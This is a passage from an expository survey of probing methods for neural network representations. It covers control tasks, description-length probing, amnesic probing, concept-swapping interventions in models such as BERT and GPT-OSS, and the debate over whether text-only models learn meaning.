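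Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones, doesn't measure how much the network contributes to the real-tag score. The larger probe's 92.8% on random tags shows that it can memorise, but not that it reached 97.3% on real tags by memorising. If ELMo represents parts of speech clearly, a probe may use that representation because it is easier than memorising thousands of words. Selectivity is more useful for choosing a probe, because the one with 10 units tags almost as well as the one with 1,000 and has much less capacity to memorise.

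It can also change how we compare layers. Hewitt and Liang applied linear probes to both of ELMo's contextual layers and to an untrained network that received ELMo's word representations as input.

| Source of activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

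The probe was barely more accurate on the real tags when it used ELMo's second layer than when it used an untrained network, but its accuracy on the random tags was about ten points lower. This suggests that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must rely more on something ELMo has learned, since it can rely less on recognising individual words.

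A less selective probe is sometimes the better choice. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as a subject's verb. In the control version, each word type always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A simple probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative, but it was over three points more accurate on the real task. A simple probe may be unable to detect some of what ELMo has learned about sentence structure.

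Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Later work questioned whether only the probe can learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained tags by prompting a pretrained language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective. If a pretrained network can help with learning arbitrary pairs of words and tags, accuracy on a control task doesn't measure the probe alone.

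### Description length

Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the probe's training data before its results clearly differed between the trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang had to choose the right size of probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that both were indirect ways of measuring how much effort it takes to learn the task from the activations. They propose measuring this effort in bits.

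Alice and Bob both have the activations for a long list of words, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability p, an efficient code can send that tag in −log₂ p bits. A tag with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a tag with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15. A better probe therefore makes the message shorter. But Bob starts without a trained probe, and training one requires tags that Alice hasn't sent yet.

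The "online code" gets around this by sending the tags in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, compress the following block, and continue to the end of the list. With S blocks, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(tags in block i+1 | activations in block i+1), summed over i = 1, …, S−1

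where K is the number of possible tags, t₁ is the number of words in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the tags follow a pattern that a few examples reveal, the probe becomes accurate early and most of the list is cheap to send. If the probe has to memorise each word, many blocks are expensive.

For example, suppose the list has 16 words and there are four possible tags. The probabilities below are invented.

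| Block | Words | Probability of each real tag | Bits | Probability of each random tag | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | | 13.2 | | 24 |

Sending all 16 tags uncompressed would take 32 bits. After training on all 16 words, a probe might do equally well on both kinds of tags, so a test at that point would show no difference. The description length still differs because it includes the bits needed to send the tags while the probe was learning.

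Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task. They used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. Layer 0 is the bottom layer, and the lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
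| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This layer contains no information about context, which is sometimes needed to predict the real tags but never the random ones. But the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode, because the probe needed many more examples to learn them. On layer 1, they took more than five times as many. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten different probe designs. Eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags, but the random tags had the greater description length with all ten.

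They also tried a second code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly and removes units that the probe doesn't need. It gave similar code lengths. On layer 1, a probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units feeding its last two layers, while a probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260.

The method separates real tags from random ones more clearly than it separates trained networks from untrained ones. On a larger collection of text, sending the real tags took 462 kilobits with ELMo's bottom layer and 192 with its first contextual layer. When the researchers replaced all the weights above the bottom layer with random ones, it took 294 kilobits, so the random network achieved 62% of the trained network's saving over the bottom layer. For semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, it achieved only 9%. The reason may be that a probe can often get a tag from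 nearby words but needs a trained network to work out the roles. But the gap is smaller with the code that counts weights, which gives 77% for tags and 57% for roles.

A simpler remedy may be to fix the test data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that almost all of the 17 probing datasets they examined repeat many training items in the test set. They removed the test items that a probe could answer by recalling a training item, then compared the language models BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised versions. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell more with the random networks. When the task was to divide sentences into short phrases, for instance, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% with BERT and by 25% with the random version. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that ordinary probes can distinguish trained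 networks from random ones once the test items that can be answered by memorising are removed.

### The objection from information theory

All of these methods try to separate what the network has encoded from what the probe has learned. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the distinction makes no sense if the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation contains. They define that amount as the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R,

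I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe gives an estimate. The average number of bits that a tag costs under the probe can never be lower than H(T | R), so a probe can underestimate the information in a representation but cannot overestimate it. The most accurate probe gives the closest estimate. On this view researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, and preferring a weaker one only makes the measurement worse.

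The argument has an awkward consequence because of the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio applied to layers. Let S be the sentence and R the activations that BERT computes for it.

1. BERT computes R from S alone, so R can't hold more information about the tags than S does: I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
2. Activations are long lists of numbers, so two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same ones. In principle, then, someone could work back from R to S, and S can't hold more information about the tags than R does: I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
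3. The two amounts are therefore equal: I(T; R) = I(T; S).

BERT's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about parts of speech, or any other property of the sentence, as the sentence itself. This can be proved without running an experiment. The proof does not depend on how BERT was trained, so it also applies to a network with random weights, provided that different sentences produce different activations. Containing information is not enough for understanding, since a printed page contains the information in its text without understanding it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would measure how much context helps to determine a tag, which is a fact about language, and would reveal nothing about the network.

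The ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table that returns the tag a word had in the training data and, for a new word, the most common tag. Maximising selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues also object to this, asking why memorising should count against a probe when people have to memorise words to learn a language. They are right about people, but Hewitt and Liang were worried that a probe that memorises tags tells us little about the network, because it learns them from labels that researchers supplied after the network's training had ended.

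### How easily a probe can extract the information

Hewitt and Liang had already acknowledged that a powerful enough probe could learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. The usual reply to this objection, which Alain and Bengio illustrate with their lion photograph, is that a network can make information easier to extract even though it can't add any. Ease of extraction matters inside the network too. Each layer can perform only a limited computation on what it receives, so information that would take a million labelled examples and a separate classifier to recover is of little use to the next layer.

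Pimentel and colleagues accept this as another way to interpret probing, and their own experiments support it. They trained powerful probes on a multilingual version of BERT and on fastText, a set of static word embeddings, in 11 languages. In English, the uncertainty about a tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so BERT's advantage was about 4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish, for example, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

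The theory rules out the Turkish result. Anyone who can recover the sentence from BERT's activations can look up the fastText embedding of each word, so BERT must contain at least as much information as fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the probes having too few examples to recover all the information in BERT. Even though the probes were chosen for their power, the experiment had measured how easily they could extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers study ease of extraction and define it more rigorously.

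The small difference between BERT and fastText also reflects the choice of task. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so tagging is a weak test of whether a network represents anything beyond individual words. When the probes had to name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object, BERT did better than fastText in all 11 languages. But its largest advantage, in English, was still only 12% of the total uncertainty.

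Voita and Titov's description length is one way to quantify ease of extraction. It depends on the kind of probe and the order of the examples, so it measures how easy the extraction is for a particular learner. This is less of a problem when comparing two networks with the same probe than when judging how much a single network has learned.

### Linear probes on random features

Many researchers settled on linear probes because they are simple and comparatively selective. But Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that recovering a property with a weighted sum does not prove that the network did the difficult part of the computation and arranged its representation around that property. They build on an older mathematical result about random features, which are quantities computed from the input with random weights. With enough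 of them, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

They demonstrate this in a simulation where each input represents a point in a square and the task is to recover its two coordinates. The network computes its activations from 256 fixed random cosine waves of the coordinates, so it never receives the coordinates directly. They used R² to measure how well a linear probe recovered the coordinates, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. With random weights, R² reached about 1 once the network had around 100 activations. At that size, a linear probe could read the coordinates from an untrained network as well as from one trained to report them.

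To tell these networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also predict in the opposite direction. An ordinary probe predicts the coordinates from the activations, and its score is the forward R². "Reverse predictivity" is the share of the variation in the activations that a weighted sum of the coordinates can predict:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖²

Here f(x) is the list of activations for an input x, z(x) is the list of coordinates, and E is the average over inputs. W and μ are the weights and constants that give the best predictions. The numerator is the variation that the coordinates don't predict, and the denominator is the total variation.

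Suppose a layer has five activations that vary by equal amounts. The first is the horizontal position of a dot, and the other four are uncorrelated with that position. A linear probe can read the position perfectly from the first activation, so the forward R² is 1. But the position predicts only one fifth of the layer's variation, so the reverse R² is 0.2.

The simulation gave the following results for networks with 1,024 activations. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

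| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Weight decay matters because reading a coordinate from activations that barely change requires large weights. Penalising those weights favours activations that vary mostly with the coordinates. In the network with weight decay, the activations form a flat copy of the square. The random network bends the square into a curved surface, and the linear probe does not use the directions in which it bends.

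These networks were small and had to output only two coordinates, so they show only what can happen in principle. The larger models that Kutluozen and colleagues tested were all vision models. One experiment used drawings of scenes with four people and two animals in known positions. A linear probe recovered the positions from DINOv3, a model trained on images without labels, with an average forward R² of 0.88. A network of the same design with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 after the researchers tuned the probe. Random features had matched the trained model in the simulation, but they did not at this more realistic size. The relative gap was larger for reverse R², which was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the random network.

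The score of 0.18 is less low than it looks because 1 was unattainable. DINOv3's activations vary in so many directions that 12 position coordinates could account for at most 61% of the variation in one of the two drawing styles. They accounted for 21%, about a third of the maximum, compared with a twentieth for the random network. Testing a probe on the style it wasn't trained on lowered the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network.

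However, reverse predictivity is not a general measure of how much a network has learned. On two standard image collections, the probed properties were easier to decode from the trained model than from its random version, but the trained model had a lower reverse R². Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had a higher forward R² and a lower reverse R². A model that represents more things uses a smaller share of its activations for each one.

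A network can represent a property and still get a low reverse R², because the score measures only how much of the variation in the activations the property accounts for when encoded along straight directions. For example, a network could encode positions faithfully along a curve, which a weighted sum can't follow. Kutluozen and colleagues expect the method to work unchanged on language models, but they did not test any. Parts of speech would probably score low in a language model, which has to encode much else about a sentence. The model might still depend on that small share of its activations to predict the next word, and researchers can only find out by changing those activations.

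## Removing and swapping encoded information: whether the network uses what a probe finds

Evidence that a network uses a property has to come from an intervention. Researchers remove the property from the network's activations, or replace one value of it with another, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the property.

### Properties that cannot help with the task

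In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which probes could read a property that had stayed constant throughout a network's training data. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They started from MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 training pairs, and kept only the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Telling past from present tense doesn't help a network on these pairs, because every main verb is in the past tense. For comparison, they also trained networks of the same design on the same number of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment with pairs in which every subject was singular, and with pairs in which every object was singular.

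The table shows how well probes could then tell past from present, or singular from plural, on sentences that contained both. Guessing would score 50%. The figures are for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages the activations for its words. Some networks started training with pretrained static word embeddings, and others with random ones.

| Property | Ready-made embeddings, property varied | Ready-made embeddings, property constant | Random start, property varied | Random start, property constant |
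|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probes did about equally well whether or not the property could have helped with the network's task. Memorising words cannot explain this, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training sentences. Much of the information came from the static embeddings, which already encode a good deal about tense and number. Training on past-tense sentences did not push the network to use or discard that information.

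The past-tense collection probably included some present-tense sentences, because the researchers sorted sentences with automatic rules that agreed with an existing set of tense labels 89% of the time. A second experiment avoided this problem by using made-up strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with fewer activations, although these networks were just as good at the task. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a smaller network may hold less irrelevant information because it has less room for it.

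### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing removes a property from a network's activations and measures how much worse the network then does its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT, which learns by predicting words in a sentence.

1. Record BERT's final representations of a large number of words, and train a linear probe to predict a property such as part of speech from them.
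2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common label.
4. Have BERT predict words from the stripped representations, and compare its accuracy with the original.
5. Remove the same number of randomly chosen directions instead, and measure the accuracy again.

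The last step is necessary because any large change to the activations may do damage, whatever information it removes.

A direction is a list of weights w, and removing it from a representation h means computing

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

where w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The invented jumping probe from the start had the direction (1, −1). The kangaroo's activations were (5, 3), so w·h is 2, w·w is also 2, and the formula subtracts (1, −1) to give (4, 4). The tortoise's activations were (4, 4) to begin with, and since w·h is 0 they stay the same. The two animals now have identical representations. A network that had relied on the difference would have to continue a story about a kangaroo at a fence exactly as it continues one about a tortoise.

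The table shows the results for six properties. BERT's word accuracy before any removal was high, at about 94%, because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
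| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about four. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because 738 directions were removed from representations with only 768 dimensions, which leaves very little whichever directions are chosen.

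Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not predict how important a property is to the network. They found no significant correlation between the two (p = 0.871), but with only six properties, the test could have missed even a strong correlation. The drops in BERT's accuracy after each removal are also hard to compare, as the paper acknowledges, because the number of directions removed differs so much between properties. Phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion, because probes detected them more accurately than grammatical relations, yet BERT's final prediction did not depend on them.

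BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed information about where phrases end from one layer at a time, the removal did the most harm at layer 6 of 12. A finding that a network does not use a property therefore applies only to the layer where the researchers removed it.

With the word hidden, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". We would expect this if BERT uses parts of speech to decide when a small grammatical word is due.

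### Removing more than intended

A drop in accuracy shows that the network used something in the removed directions, but this may not be the property the researchers meant to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can rely on other features even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

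This happens because training a probe tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Suppose one activation is 1 for sentences with a negation word such as "never" and −1 for the rest, while another is 1 for contradictions and −1 for the rest. Suppose also that in the probe's training data every contradiction contains a negation word and no other sentence does, so the activations are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A probe for negation could use only the first activation, which would put its boundary at a distance of 1 from each point. Adding the two activations increases that distance to √2, so training tends towards the sum. Removing the direction (1, 1) then turns both points into (0, 0), and the network also loses the difference between contradictions and other sentences. The proof holds even if the correlation is not perfect, as long as the other feature lines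 up with the property in the cases closest to the boundary.

Kumar and colleagues tested removal on a classifier that detected contradictions without using negation. They had trained it only on sentences that all contained negation or all lacked it, so it could not have learned to rely on the difference. Removing information about negation should therefore not have reduced its accuracy. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

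Elazar and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem and added a check. After removing a property, they gave BERT the correct label for each word and retrained the prediction step. If the removal had taken out only that property, this should restore accuracy. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered to 97%, about the same as when BERT received the labels with nothing removed. With grammatical relations it recovered to only 74%, so the removal must have taken out other information too.

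The objection by Kumar and colleagues mainly weakens findings that a network uses a property, because removing too much information can make an unused property look used, but can hardly hide one that the network does use. The objection therefore does little to weaken the finding that BERT's last step does not use phrase boundaries. That finding is still open to doubt, because the method removes only what a weighted sum can read. After the researchers removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read them with a loss of only 6 to 13 points, so some of the information had survived in another form.

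### Swapping words and roles

Removing information tests only whether a network does worse, and many kinds of damage have that effect. Swapping one value for another is a stricter test, because the network should then give one particular new answer, which random damage is unlikely to produce. Researchers have done this in networks that play board games by changing the encoded state of a square. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, changed a language model's encoding of which words it has read and what part each word plays in the sentence.

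Their method, DISCOVER, starts from a puzzle about word order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one list of numbers for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. The network must somehow record which word is the subject. The hypothesis behind DISCOVER is that it combines each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object, and adds up the combinations:

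h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

fᵢ is the list of numbers for a filler, and rᵢ is the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. W mixes the resulting numbers and b shifts them to match the network's activations.

Suppose that "cats" is (1, 4), "dogs" is (3, 2), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, W and b, the calculation runs:

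- Cats as subject: (1, 4, 0, 0)
- Dogs as object: (0, 0, 3, 2)
- "Cats chase dogs": (1, 4, 3, 2)
- "Dogs chase cats": (3, 2, 1, 4)

To change the subject from cats to dogs, we subtract (1, 4, 0, 0) and add (3, 2, 0, 0). The result is (3, 2, 3, 2), which stands for "dogs chase dogs". In a real network, W spreads each combination over all the activations, so an edit changes every one of them by a small, exact amount.

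The researchers have to propose the roles. They then adjust the fillers, the roles, W and b until the formula reproduces the network's activations as closely as possible. The match may still be poor. For small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the formula worked well when each role was a letter's position counted from the end, but poorly when positions were counted from the start.

The main test ran GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI that anyone can download, on six tasks: simple arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. The researchers replaced the model's representations of the input, at every layer, with those given by the formula. This lowered the model's score by less than 2.4 percentage points on average on each task. The roles that worked best were specific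 to the task, such as "adjective that describes the object", and each word's representation had to include information about all the words before it.

They then made 31 kinds of edit to the model's representations. On average, the model gave the answer that matched the edit 90.3% of the time. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in the model's representation of −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Edits to which function a program called worked 95% of the time.

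Other edits moved a word or clause to a new role. For example, the model read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the edit moved "polite" from the object to the subject. When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective this way worked in 98.0% of cases. Moving a whole relative clause worked in 95.8%, although the model also had to change a verb. When the edit moved "who recommended the astronauts" to a plural noun, the model had to write "who recommend" instead of "who recommends".

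To test whether these edits did more than change the order of the words, McCoy and colleagues compared edits that respected the structure of the sentence with edits that respected only the order. Only the first kind worked well. They also tried editing only the representation of the target word. This was almost enough to replace one word with another, but much less effective for moving a word to a new role, so the model seems to spread information about structure over several words.

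A separate experiment tested whether the model combines words with roles or has an unrelated pattern for each pair, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object". The researchers fitted the formula again without certain pairs, so that the fitting data might never include "scientist" as a subject, and then used it on sentences that contained those pairs. If the patterns were unrelated, the formula could do no better than distribute the leftover words at random, which for n words succeeds once in n! attempts, or one time in six for three words. When several pairs were new, the formula did much better than this on five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic.

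These pairs were new to the formula but not to GPT-OSS, which was certainly trained on sentences with a scientist as the subject. The experiment therefore shows how the model organises its representations, but not whether it can handle combinations absent from its training data. McCoy and colleagues point out that neural networks often fail on such combinations.

The edits are good evidence that GPT-OSS uses a representation of who did what to whom in the sentence, which a list of words that tend to appear together would not contain. They do not show that it represents the scene the sentence describes. To put a sentence about economists and tourists into the present tense, a model must match each noun to its verb, but it does not need information about what economists or tourists are.

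### How a linear probe follows from roles and fillers

If a network's representations have this structure, one can work out a linear probe without training it on labelled examples. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive it in three steps. Undo the mixing by W as far as possible, pick out whatever is combined with the role of interest, and compare the result with each possible filler. All three steps are weighted sums, so together they form a single linear probe:

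W_probe = F(uⱼᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺ and b_probe = −W_probe b

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the closest available substitute for an inverse, and F is a matrix with one row for each filler. The vector uⱼ has a dot product of 1 with the vector for role j and 0 with the vector for every other role. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the filler unchanged.

In the example with cats and dogs, the subject probe has the weights (1, 4, 0, 0) for "cats" and (3, 2, 0, 0) for "dogs". The sentence "cats chase dogs" has the activations (1, 4, 3, 2), which give scores of 1 + 16 = 17 for "cats" and 3 + 8 = 11 for "dogs", so the probe correctly outputs "cats". The object probe has the same nonzero weights in the last two places.

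Zhang and McCoy built such probes for six models, including GPT-OSS, and tested them on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The probes were about as accurate as ordinary trained ones, which suggests that a subject probe and an object probe read the same representation of a word in two different roles. The method also connects reading with editing, since one formula gives both the probe's weights and the changes needed to swap one word for another.

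The study also found that a network can use information that linear probes largely miss. Some small recurrent networks learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers without mistakes. Linear probes on these networks, whether trained or derived, did poorly for certain positions in the sequence. Yet when Zhang and McCoy replaced a network's representation with the one from their formula, the network still produced the right sequence almost every time. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks or ignores a property.

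### One edit that changes several answers

The edits to GPT-OSS changed how the model interpreted its input. In work published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside a language model, and replacing France with China changed several of its answers at once. This result also bears on what information a model uses, although the method is not strictly probing because it is not a trained classifier.

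Suppose a model had memorised the capital, currency and main language of France as separate entries. An edit that changed "Paris" to "Beijing" would then leave the answers "the euro" and "French" as they were, and changing all three would take three edits. If a single edit switches all three to the right answers for China, it is more likely that the model works out each answer from one shared representation of the country than that it memorised them separately.

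The swap is evidence against stored pairs of questions and answers, but not against memorisation in general. The model may well have memorised that Beijing is the capital of China, and may retrieve this fact whenever it processes a question about capitals together with a representation of China. The swap also does not rule out reliance on surface regularities. "China" and "Beijing" often appear together, as do "France" and "Paris", and swapping a shared representation built from such associations could also change several answers at once. A harder test would use questions whose answers the model has to work out from several facts about a country.

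### When a swap succeeds too easily

An intervention is convincing only if it could have failed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that some swaps succeed on any network, including one that has learned nothing.

They studied a common way of testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. In one task, the network had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. An algorithm could find the answer by checking whether the giver was named first or second, then outputting the other name. If the network works this way, replacing the result of that check with the result from a sentence in which Juana is the giver should change the answer to Kristi.

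The researchers do not know in advance where the network keeps this result, so they train a map φ to find it. The map turns the activations h into a new list of the same length. Some entries of that list are then replaced with those from the other sentence, and the map runs backwards to give the edited activations:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some entries taken from φ(h*))

where h* is the representation of the other sentence. The map can be linear, or it can be a neural network in its own right. Training adjusts it until the swaps have the effect that the algorithm predicts.

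Sutter and colleagues tried this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the swaps worked perfectly in untrained models of every size, which still had random weights. These models could not complete the sentences, so they had no algorithm for the map to find, and the map itself must have supplied what the swaps needed. The researchers measured success on examples they had not used to train the map, so it had not simply memorised its training examples.

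The paper also proves that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that different inputs always give different activations, and that every possible output can be reached from each layer. The second assumption also appeared in the argument that BERT's activations hold all the information in a sentence. Here too, if the activations identify the input completely, a powerful enough map can compute which answer a swap should produce and set the activations to give that answer. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. The experiments show that training can find one, at least for this task.

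Linear maps did not succeed as easily. On the largest Pythia model, they came close to perfect only at the end of training, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. DISCOVER's edits have a further safeguard, because the researchers fitted the formula to the network's activations and never to the outcome of a swap. But a rule that allows only linear maps would miss anything a network encodes in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Earlier researchers faced the same problem when they had to choose the size of a probe, and they turned to control tasks.

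## Stories and programs: probing for meaning in models trained only on text

Some researchers hold that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however well it writes. Others have tested this claim by probing such models for the situation a text describes, such as how much liquid is left in a beaker or which way a robot is facing.

### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, call anything observable about language its form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across:

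M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression from the set E and i is an intent from the set I. To understand an expression e is to work out the intent i behind it. Intents concern something outside language, which can be abstract, like a bank account. A language model is trained only on expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn from these alone which intent goes with which expression.

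Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. They also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

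Current chatbots give much better answers to such questions, but they are not a clean test of the argument because many also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers. Even a good answer would not settle the matter of principle, because an octopus that gave excellent advice about bears still could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume, rather than show, that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the things it stands for. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although none exists. We would still recognise postage stamps if a country made them out of glass or tracked them entirely online, because what matters is how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role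 among other concepts, and reference is one optional part of that role. Text can teach these roles because human thought produced it, just as the moon's movements can teach us about gravity because gravity produced them.

Piantadosi and Hill's evidence that language models have learned such roles is weaker than their philosophical point. They cite success on Winograd schemas, but a model may solve these in other ways. The sentence "people stick stamps on letters" expresses a relation between concepts, but it also adds to a pattern of which words appear together. They do accept that if meaning lies in how a model's internal states relate to one another, the training data and design alone can't settle whether a model has it. Researchers have to examine the internal states, which makes the view testable.

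*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further replies. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that words can refer to things because of how a community has used them, so a model trained on that community's text may refer to the same things. People who have never seen the Andromeda galaxy can still talk about it. Ellie Pavlick, like Piantadosi and Hill, thinks researchers should settle the question by studying representations. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, roughly half thought text could be enough for a model to gain more than a trivial understanding of language.

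### Beakers and rooms

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) probed for situations that change as a text goes on. The first dataset, Alchemy, has 3,657 training texts and 245 test texts about seven beakers. Each text begins with the contents of every beaker, for instance "the first beaker has 2 green", and continues with instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing. If an instruction drains two units from the first beaker, that beaker is then empty, although the text never states this. The second dataset comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. Its 4,000 training transcripts and 500 test transcripts describe a player who moves between rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The test games took place in worlds that were not in the training set.

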